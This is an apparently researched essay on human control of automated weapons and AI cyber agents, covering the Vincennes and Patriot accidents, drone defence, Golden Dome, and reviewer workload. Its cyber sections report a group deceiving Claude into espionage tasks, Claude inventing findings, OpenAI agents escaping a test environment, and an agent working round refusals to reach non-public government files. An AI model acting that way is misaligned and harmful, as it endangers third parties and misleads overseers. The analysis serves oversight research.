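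The limits people set beforehand matter as much as the mode. A crew can close off the sector where its own aircraft return, exclude anything slower than a missile, or keep a gun in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so that it does everything except shoot. Such limits work only for situations that somebody foresaw. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips meant to decoy missiles. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri.

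### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner, bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and flew towards the ship. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and eight seconds passed between first radar detection and missile impact. Captain William Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He would have had far less time against a sea-skimming missile, but he was giving most of his attention to the gunboats.

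The misidentification began with a radio signal. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded query, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). An operator on the Vincennes selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His display accepted replies only from a set area, called a gate, which stayed over the airport while the airliner flew on. As a result, he read a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground and travelled unusually far because of the layers of air over the Gulf that day. The operator wrongly correlated the code with the airliner and announced an F-14.

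The ship's main computer never linked the military code to the airliner, and its tapes contradict what several of the crew reported or later remembered.

| | Crew's reports and recollections | Ship's computer |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Military code linked to F-14s | Only the type of code that airliners use |
| Height | Falling, to about 7,800 feet | Rising throughout, to 13,500 feet |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |

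A changed track number may explain part of the difference. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, while the frigate USS Sides was following it as 4131. When the software matched the two tracks, the airliner kept 4131, and 4474 went to an American jet returning to its carrier. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

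The official report does not describe that exchange and concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred. It based this on finding that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have asked about the old number, 4474. The report's own timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the shot. He got data on an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew remembered. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article from the Naval Postgraduate School, also examines the swapped numbers as a possible cause.

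The investigators preferred a psychological explanation. They thought the man who reported the descent had become convinced of an attack and unconsciously made the data fit. One remembered height, 7,800 feet, was the airliner's height as it fell, half a minute after the missile hit it. Both explanations may be right, since a crew that already expected a diving fighter would have accepted a wrong number more easily.

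The aircraft's correct height was available all along, but the large screens in front of Rogers couldn't show it. Officers had to read it from a small text display at their own consoles. Rogers's adviser on air threats had this display in front of him but didn't check it, because he trusted the men reporting. On the Sides, the captain saw a steady climb and no radar emissions, and judged the aircraft to be an airliner. Cox writes that the captain didn't share this judgement because he assumed the Vincennes had better information.

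Writers often use the case to argue that people should have trusted the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The investigation supports only part of that claim. Aegis recorded the airliner's height, speed and code correctly, and the report concluded that a captain who relied on the computer alone might not have fired. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis had never been able to identify an aircraft's type and that people had to do this. One operator had entered the airliner as "unknown, assumed enemy", and another later tagged it as an F-14.

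A system following an automatic rule could easily have fired too, and sooner. Rogers had announced that he would engage at 20 nautical miles, but he waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away, which gave it another minute and a half. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wanted American ships to presume that an airliner was harmless only if it was above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 was at about half that height. The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, while General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal.

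### The Patriot accidents of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado began its descent to a base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria were so broad that an ordinary landing approach met them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of just the ones Iraq was known to have.

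Several safeguards then failed. The Tornado's IFF transponder did not reply, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. They fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

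US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed those rules among the causes, though it didn't dispute that the crew had followed them.

After this accident, commanders wanted to restore human control with a second look before any shot, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. Hawley recounts that in April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The officer had either forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode or never known it, and the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker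 searched for a missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed, killing the pilot.

Central Command's investigation instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a *Washington Post* article in the AI Incident Database. The cause matters for the remedy, because better criteria could stop software from mislabelling a real jet but would do little about an object that interference had created. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) reports that Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery in the war, also described tracks of missiles that weren't there. Operators had to work out whether each track was real.

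Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that a series of tests had shown the army that the software misclassified aircraft, but that the crews' training never covered the problem. The general who commissioned the study complained of the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley was reluctant to blame them, because they had done what the army taught them to do.

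The automation also did its main job. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by the Pentagon's outside advisers, records that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same month. The two mistaken engagements amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American batteries, because real missiles were as rare as the rocket launchers in the earlier detector example. With nine real missiles, the army would have had to make fewer than one mistake per 450,000 sorties to keep mistakes below 1 per cent of engagements.

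These accidents, usually cited as reasons to distrust the machine, do give reason to doubt its labels and crews who have no other evidence. They are weaker evidence for manual control in general, because according to the British account the crew themselves launched the missile at the Tornado. Evidence from outside the battery, such as a wider air picture, would have helped that night, just as the judgement of the crew of the Sides would have helped the Vincennes. The Defense Science Board found that American air defence systems were still far from sharing and matching tracks as routinely as people assumed.

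The army's briefing after the war, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), recommended manual operation and warned against batteries working alone. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control. The Air Force had already gone further after the second accident and barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

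Hawley came to doubt that a supervisor can be relied on at all. The general who commissioned the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

### Drone swarms

A long-range attack drone of the Iranian Shahed type flies at about 50 metres per second, so the ship in the first example would have nine minutes after such a drone came over the horizon, which is ample time for a person to approve a shot. Time runs short when many drones attack together, and when sensors detect small drones late. If 100 drones approach at that speed and the defenders first detect them five kilometres away, the defenders have 100 seconds. An officer who needs five seconds for each approval can deal with only 20 drones in that time.

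AI first helps find the drones. In 2024 General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe, described a Ukrainian network of nearly 10,000 microphones, costing a few hundred dollars each, that picks up the sound of drone engines. Computers combine the reports into tracks and send them to mobile gun crews. Image recognition can also aim a gun or steer an interceptor drone in the last seconds of its flight. Allen Control Systems, an American company, makes a machine-gun turret called Bullfrog that finds and follows drones by itself. In 2024 the company said the turret needed a person's approval to fire, but could fire without it if the government wanted.

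The limits that make automatic guns tolerable at sea are weaker against drones. A drone flying at fifty metres per second is as fast as a light aircraft, so limiting fire by speed no longer protects civilians. A small drone may also resemble a bird or one of the defender's own drones. Over a town, bullets that miss can fall on people. One compromise is for a person to check that no friendly aircraft are due in a small zone, then approve it for a short time. The guns then fire at anything that enters the zone, without a person judging each target.

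People as well as software can misidentify aircraft in crowded skies. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait in what Central Command called apparent friendly fire. Ground-based air defences were suspected first. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays reports, which Central Command had not confirmed, that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles while responding to Iranian drones. If the reports are right, a pilot made the mistake, and a ban on automatic mode would not have prevented it.

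Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. The jet's two crew members ejected safely. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the accident, and a near miss with another jet, to many problems, some systemic.

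Recent US orders favour speed. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told officials to record every delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes changes to how the Pentagon buys, reviews and fields this equipment, but no change to who must approve a shot. Delay does carry a risk that is reasonable to record, but every check will look like a drawback unless mistaken engagements and near misses are recorded too.

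### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the whole United States. In his executive order of January 2025, he called for interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile while its engines are still burning, and for satellites that track missiles continuously. Software would have to do tracking and weapon assignment on a far larger scale, handing each track from one satellite to the next, combining it with radar reports and choosing an interceptor.

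Time is short here too, although the missile starts thousands of kilometres away. A solid-fuelled intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes. If the satellites need 45 seconds to detect the launch and establish a track, 135 seconds of the burn remain for the decision and the interceptor's flight. Every second a person takes to decide shortens the distance an interceptor can cover. Thirty seconds of deliberation would cut the flight time to 105 seconds. Since the area one interceptor can cover grows roughly with the square of its flight time, the United States would then need about 65 per cent more interceptors in orbit. Planners will be tempted to avoid this by removing human approval.

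A mistake could also be worse than at sea. A rocket carrying a satellite or a crew looks much like a missile in its first minutes, and an interceptor would hit it over or near the country that launched it. It would help to check each new launch against announced space flights, which software can do before any alarm. A false warning between nuclear powers would be even more dangerous.

The executive order does not address who would approve a shot. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons exempted defensive systems from its special senior review if people supervise them and they protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. It called this "local defense", which describes a Phalanx much better than interceptors orbiting the earth. If 15 seconds or less remain for a decision, the practical choice is probably either to approve shots in advance, by setting the conditions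 under which the system may fire, or to accept that some missiles will burn out before anyone approves a shot.

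## Cyber attack and defence by AI agents

Network defenders have long approved automatic action in advance, as the operators of Golden Dome may have to. Mail filters hold back suspicious messages, and antivirus software quarantines suspicious files. If the software is wrong, someone can restore the message or file, but nobody can undo the interception of a rocket. How much to automate in a network therefore depends on which actions people can undo and how much time they have. The choice matters more now that defenders and intruders can both use AI agents to carry out long series of actions.

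### From log entries to an incident

Defenders combine three main kinds of source. Logs record who signed in, which files they opened and where data went. Security software on laptops and servers raises an alert when a program behaves like known malicious software. Threat reports from other organisations list addresses and files that attackers have used before.

Suppose a payroll clerk's account signs in at 2.10 a.m. from a country where she has never worked. Four minutes later the account connects to a server it has never used, and at 2.20 the server sends a large amount of data to an address on a threat list. Each event could be innocent, because the clerk may be on holiday or have a new duty, and the address may now belong to a backup service. The software groups the three events into one incident because the first two share an account, the last two share a server, and all three fall within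 ten minutes.

Correlation goes wrong here in much the same ways as in radar tracking. Many networks assign addresses to machines temporarily, so the address of the clerk's laptop at noon may belong to a printer an hour later. If the clocks of two logs disagree, the software can blame the wrong machine, much as the crew of the Vincennes may have read the data of a jet that had been given an old track number. If the software links all alerts that involve a heavily used server, such as the company's mail server, it merges hundreds of unrelated events into one incident. It can also fail to link the steps of a patient intruder, because steps that are days apart look like separate minor oddities.

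Next, the software scores the incident. Suppose intruders control one account in 10,000 on a given night, and the three events have likelihood ratios of 50, 10 and 20. If the events are independent, the software can multiply the ratios, which raises the probability of an intrusion to about 50 per cent. But a clerk finishing the payroll from a hotel abroad could produce both of the first two events, so they may not be independent. If their combined ratio is only 60 instead of 500, the probability is about 11 per cent.

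Language models can read logs alongside written threat reports and explain an incident in plain English. This exposes them to prompt injection, because an intruder chooses some of the text in the logs, such as file names. The amount of data that left the network is safer evidence than this text for triggering an automatic response.

### What a wrong response costs

| Response | How to undo it | Cost if the alarm was false |
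|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Reconnect it within minutes | One person can't work |
| Isolate a shared server | Reconnect it, though unfinished work may be lost | Everyone who relies on it stops; in a hospital, treatment may wait |
| Suspend an account | Restore access | One person is locked out, or every program that uses the account fails |
| Install a patch (a correction to the software) | Return to the old version, if the machine still starts | Software may fail on many machines at once |
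| Erase a machine and reinstall it | Only from a backup | Data and evidence are gone |

On average, a response is worthwhile if the probability of an attack exceeds C / (C + L), where C is the cost of responding to a false alarm and L is the loss that the response prevents in a real attack. Suppose the theft of the payroll data would cost $100,000. Suspending the clerk's account by mistake costs perhaps $300 in lost work, so the software should suspend it if the probability is above 0.3 per cent. Isolating the payroll server on payday might cost $50,000, which raises the threshold to 33 per cent. If the probability is 11 per cent, the software should suspend the account at once and ask a person whether to isolate the server.

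Patches are the least predictable response in the table. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could no longer start, and staff had to repair them by hand. Installing an update on a few machines first limits such damage but leaves the rest exposed for longer.

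Intruders can also exploit automatic responses. If a system suspends every account that has an odd sign-in, an intruder can lock out a whole department by causing odd sign-ins on its accounts. Limiting automatic suspensions per hour, and requiring a person to approve any beyond the limit, reduces this risk while keeping most of the benefit of automation.

### How an agent adapts during an intrusion

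An intrusion is a series of steps: getting in, finding out what the network contains, gaining more access and reaching the data. A simple attack script stops when a step fails in a way its author didn't foresee. A language-model agent tries a step, reads the computer's reply and uses it to choose the next step. This method suits networks particularly well because computers reply quickly and in text. An agent learns within a second whether a password works, while a targeting staff may wait days to learn what a missile hit.

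A simple calculation shows how much this adds. If an intrusion needs five steps and each has a 60 per cent chance of working, a script succeeds about 8 per cent of the time. An agent that can try three different approaches at each step succeeds 72 per cent of the time, provided that the approaches fail independently. (In practice they often fail for the same reason, so the real gain is smaller.)

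But every attempt also gives the defender a chance to detect the intruder. If the defender notices one attempt in ten and immediately shuts the intruder out, the agent's success rate falls from 72 to 34 per cent. If the defender notices three in ten, it falls to 6 per cent. Even modest detection can therefore greatly reduce a persistent agent's success, as long as a person or an automated system responds quickly.

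### The campaign that Anthropic reported

The most detailed public account of such an intrusion is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic considers the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

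The operators used software to split each attack into small technical tasks and hand them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Each task looked harmless by itself, so Anthropic could recognise an attack only by correlating the requests. The group mostly used freely available security tools and built the software that coordinated them.

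Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which reached several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, which were the move from reconnaissance to break-in, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the choice of what data to take.

| Phase | Time the AI worked | Time the operator spent |
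|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Searching and copying a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

The attackers kept a human in the loop, which took little of their time. An operator who spends ten minutes on each target every four hours can supervise 24 targets at once.

Claude also made mistakes that its operators had to catch. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. A bad password is easy to detect because the next computer rejects it, but a mistaken judgement about which documents are valuable could go unnoticed until an analyst reads them.

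The account has limits as evidence. Anthropic could observe only what the group did through Claude. In its report, it names no victims and includes no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own networks. Anthropic also sells Claude and recommends AI for defence in the same report. Still, it had little to gain from publicising that spies had deceived Claude, and it discloses Claude's errors and the small number of successes. The error rate of a 2025 model is a poor guide to the error rates of later models.

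### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was a controlled test of AI in defence. Teams built systems to find and fix vulnerabilities (flaws that an intruder could exploit) in widely used open-source software. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Teams earned points for finding a flaw, proving it was real and patching it correctly, and speed and accuracy also counted. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, describes seven finalists whose systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours in 2025 on real software projects written in C and Java.

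The organisers had planted flaws in the code, so they knew the right answers. DARPA announced that the teams found 86 per cent of these flaws and patched 68 per cent, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* gives the counts: 54 found and 43 patched, out of 63. The slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* list 70 planted flaws, which lowers the results to 77 and 61 per cent. With either total, the systems patched about 80 per cent of the planted flaws they found. All these figures combine the results of seven teams, so a user of any single system should expect less.

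The most quoted cost, $152 per task, is for each success by any team, including successes that repeated another team's work. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and language models and found 72 different flaws, 54 planted and 18 real. That comes to about $5,000 per flaw, more than 30 times the quoted cost. It may still be cheap for a serious vulnerability, since rewards for reporting one can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

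The 18 real flaws are better evidence than the planted ones because nobody designed them for a contest. Twelve were in Java programs and six in C programs, and the software's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. The teams produced 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java. Kathleen Fisher, speaking for DARPA, called the average of 45 minutes to patch a vulnerability "game changing". That average covers the time to write a patch, but maintainers must still review it and users must still install it.

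DARPA then paid finalists to look for flaws in other important open-source packages and tracked how they worked with the packages' maintainers. By the end of this second phase in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Their systems evidently work outside the contest, though this count doesn't show how many false reports the maintainers had to read.

The contest also measured offensive ability, because an attacker has to find a flaw and prove that it works. Models have shown this ability outside contests too. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI systems under test broke out of their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after OpenAI had missed weeks of warning signs.

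### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to use the internet to research public spending on medicines, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, and nobody had ordered an attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) similarly describes the task as research into medical spending. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the activity as part of the company's internal training and evaluation of models.

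The agent was an internal version that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare site. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the agent had accessed public and non-public files. He said investigators did not believe it had reached personal information and had found no wider compromise of the agency's network.

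Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived code from the site sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no password. The files the agent supposedly wrote to the server might have been charts, which the site had created on request for years. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was unclear whether the term "hack" applied.

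An email from OpenAI to the Australian agency, later made public, makes the innocent explanation hard to defend. Guest access may well have been open, but the model did more than a guest was supposed to do. OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file. The agency's security staff then confirmed the vulnerability.

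It was not an isolated case. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists four Australian bodies whose websites or systems were involved. Martin describes an analysis in which Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, linked the same groups of agents to real attack techniques against other sites, including an American university's digital library. The agents were doing ordinary data retrieval at the time.

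The breach came from an ability that also makes agents useful, which is finding another way when the first one fails. According to Albanese, the site repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way round. A researcher who can't open a page looks for the figures elsewhere, and an agent should do that too. But unless its training or permissions distinguish between a page that is missing and one it isn't allowed to open, it may treat both as obstacles to the task. Requiring a person to approve the task would not have prevented the breach, because the task was harmless. Prevention would have required either human approval of the particular step or a technical limit that blocked it.

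### Whether speed rules out approval

In the Medicare case, removing a person's approval would have saved only minutes of a delay that better monitoring could have cut by weeks. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the agency four weeks later, on 10 September. The email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public, and staff did not confirm the flaw until 15 September.

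The Chinese campaign also left time for a person to act. An agent that makes several requests per second may need hours to reach its goal, because most requests don't advance the attack. If a phase takes an hour and defensive software detects it after ten minutes, a defender who takes another ten minutes to approve a response can interrupt the phase 40 minutes before it would have finished.

Some attacks leave much less time. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Ransomware that encrypts 200 files a second would encrypt 60,000 during a five-minute wait for approval. Automatic isolation is clearly better in this case, because the defender can reconnect a wrongly isolated machine but may never recover the files.

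The number of attacks strains human approval more than the speed of any single attack. If agents let one operator attack 24 organisations at once, defenders will face more incidents with the same staff. Reviewing 500 incidents a day for ten minutes each takes 83 hours of work. A sensible answer is to let the software act first and have a person review the action afterwards where a mistake would do little harm. For example, the software isolates a laptop at once, and a person decides within the hour whether to reconnect it. This puts the human on the loop for laptops and accounts, and leaves staff more time for the payroll server, where a person should still approve each action first.

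Defenders also need to supervise their own agents. A security agent that can isolate machines and change passwords has the access an intruder wants. Coker quotes a security researcher who warned that if a leading AI company can't see in real time what its own agent is doing, other organisations should assume they can't either, unless they specifically monitor their agents.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

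The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything. AI agents strengthen this argument because failed attempts take attackers little effort. The group that used Claude failed against most of its 30 targets but still gained access to several. It also needed little custom software, so less skilled groups may be able to copy the method.

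Defenders, however, can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and one patch protects everyone who installs it. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, of which attackers' AI finds 60 and defenders' AI finds 90. If the two searches are independent, the attackers will have found about six flaws that the defenders missed. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the attackers will have even fewer left to use, provided the defenders search first.

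That advantage exists only on machines with the patches installed. On the rest, attackers can still use all 60 flaws they know about. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions shows them where the flaw was. Hospitals and factories often run old equipment that they can't easily restart or that the manufacturer no longer updates. AI has reduced the time to write a patch to less than an hour, but installing one can still take weeks. AI may therefore make well-run networks safer and neglected ones more vulnerable.

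AI developers can influence whether attackers or defenders search for flaws first. In June 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI had restricted early access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had expanded Daybreak, a programme that helps defenders patch flaws. Such a head start is useful only if defenders patch flaws before rival models become as capable.

The evidence so far does not settle whether AI agents help attackers or defenders more. DARPA's contest involved no live attackers, and Anthropic's report covers a campaign that the company could stop by closing accounts. Neither measures how much damage attacks do when both sides have equally good agents. Agents will probably help defenders more in the long run where software is maintained, but help attackers more during the transition and wherever updates are slow.

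### Why striking back is different

Automatic isolation requires the software only to detect correctly that a machine is under attack. A counter-attack also requires it to identify who is behind the attack. Intruders commonly work through rented servers or through computers they have taken over, which may belong to a hospital in a third country. If there is a 95 per cent chance that an attack is under way and, if so, a 60 per cent chance that the machine at the other end belongs to the attacker, a counter-attack has a 43 per cent chance of striking the wrong party or responding to no attack at all. More sensors inside the defender's network make detection more reliable but do little to help identify the attacker.

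The Medicare breach began with a question about spending on medicines, and even a correct trace would have led to OpenAI, which had not intended an attack. An automatic counterattack might have disrupted OpenAI's computers or those of other customers in the same data centre.

Attributing an attack can also take far longer than an automatic response would allow. In June 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread through Ukrainian accounting software and then to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug manufacturer Merck. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months later. The operation targeted Ukraine, but the program spread by itself through connected networks and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion, much of it outside Ukraine. A counter-attack built in a hurry could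 also spread beyond its target.

Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, told *Wired* in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a system called MonsterMind, which would detect foreign attacks and could strike back without human involvement. He objected that attackers could route their attacks through innocent countries, which the system might then hit. The agency has not confirmed his description. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would not cover such a system because it excludes cyber capabilities. If the other side's software also retaliated automatically, a false alarm could start an exchange of attacks that neither government had chosen.

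## What a human reviewer can check

A person who must approve every strike or counter-attack can prevent a mistake only if she notices it, and that takes time. Suppose a headquarters keeps ten reviewers on duty at all times and gives them no other work. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day. If Maven sends them 1,000 targets a day, its reported capacity before it included language models, each target gets at most about 14 minutes of one person's attention. At 5,000 a day, the reported capacity since then, each gets less than three minutes.

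Real reviewers would have less time, because they eat, hand over shifts and answer the telephone, and because targets don't arrive evenly. If half of the 5,000 targets came within six hours, the ten reviewers would have 86 seconds for each one, or 43 seconds if the rules required two people to look at every target. Manson told GZERO Media that the process already moves so fast that staff are losing the ability to cross-check.

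A headquarters can divide the review time unequally. The ten reviewers could spend one minute on each of 4,500 of the 5,000 targets and almost 20 minutes on each of the other 500, if somebody can pick out the 500 that need it. The age of the intelligence is a good criterion, and would have singled out the school at Minab. The system's own confidence score is a worse criterion, because the most dangerous mistakes are those the system makes with high confidence.

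### Approving a target and verifying it

An officer can approve a strike on the rocket launcher just by reading the recommendation and agreeing, but to verify the recommendation she has to compare it with evidence that doesn't depend on the same software or records. The times in this table are rough guesses for illustration.

| Statement on the screen | What would verify it | Time |
|---|---|---|
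| "Rocket launcher, 93%" | The original video, preferably with a view from another sensor | 2 minutes |
| "Confirmed by two sources" | The origin of each report, to rule out copies | 5 minutes |
| "Military site" | A recent picture, maps and public information | 10 minutes |
| "No civilians present" | Observation of the site until the strike | 30 minutes or more |

With three minutes, the officer can finish only the first check. That check would help if the vision model had mistaken a crane lorry for a launcher, but it wouldn't reveal that the building next to the vehicle had become a school.

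*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers in psychology, law and computing, lists three conditions for a reviewer to catch errors: the errors must be detectable, she must be able to identify them, and her intervention must work. A weakness in any one limits how many errors she can prevent. If 60 per cent of errors are visible on the screen, she notices 70 per cent of those, and her objection stops the strike 90 per cent of the time, she prevents 38 per cent of all errors. If she noticed every visible error, she would prevent 54 per cent. If she still noticed 70 per cent but had enough source data to make 90 per cent of errors visible, she would prevent 57 per cent.

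Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view of automated decisions in general, writing that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" and that a reviewer needs enough information and independence to reach her own view. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds a condition from engineering, that the reviewer must have the permission and the practical power to act on her judgement in the time available.

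A bipartisan US House bill from July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Requiring independent evidence addresses the right problem, but the bill's wording leaves a gap. An analyst's written report would count as a non-AI source even if the analyst took the label from Maven. So would an old database entry, like the one that caused the error at Minab. A better test is whether the second source could have been right when the first was wrong.

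### An experiment with 9,000 people, and one with cadets

Reviewers may also fail to use the evidence they have. On the Vincennes, the air-threat adviser did not read the airliner's altitude on his own display. Psychologists study two opposite errors in how people use a machine's advice. People show automation bias when they rely on the advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject it even though it deserves trust.

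Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own forces or the enemy's, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more pictures, which were partly obscured.

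In eight of the nine conditions, participants received advice after each answer and could then change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

The relation between knowledge of AI and trust in it was nonlinear. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew most. Few people in the sample had real expertise, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

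In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer, adviser "extensively tested" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed their answer, adviser "still in testing" | 11.4% | 4.6% |
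| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Overall, the cadets changed 6.5 per cent of their answers and the public changed 11.6 per cent. The paper's summary tables list 14 and 23 per cent, with no explanation for the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers about 60 per cent as often as the public.

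The rates for following wrong advice are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues looked separately at easier rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice results and attitudes to AI. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8 per cent of the time, still less often than members of the public, who followed it 18 per cent of the time.

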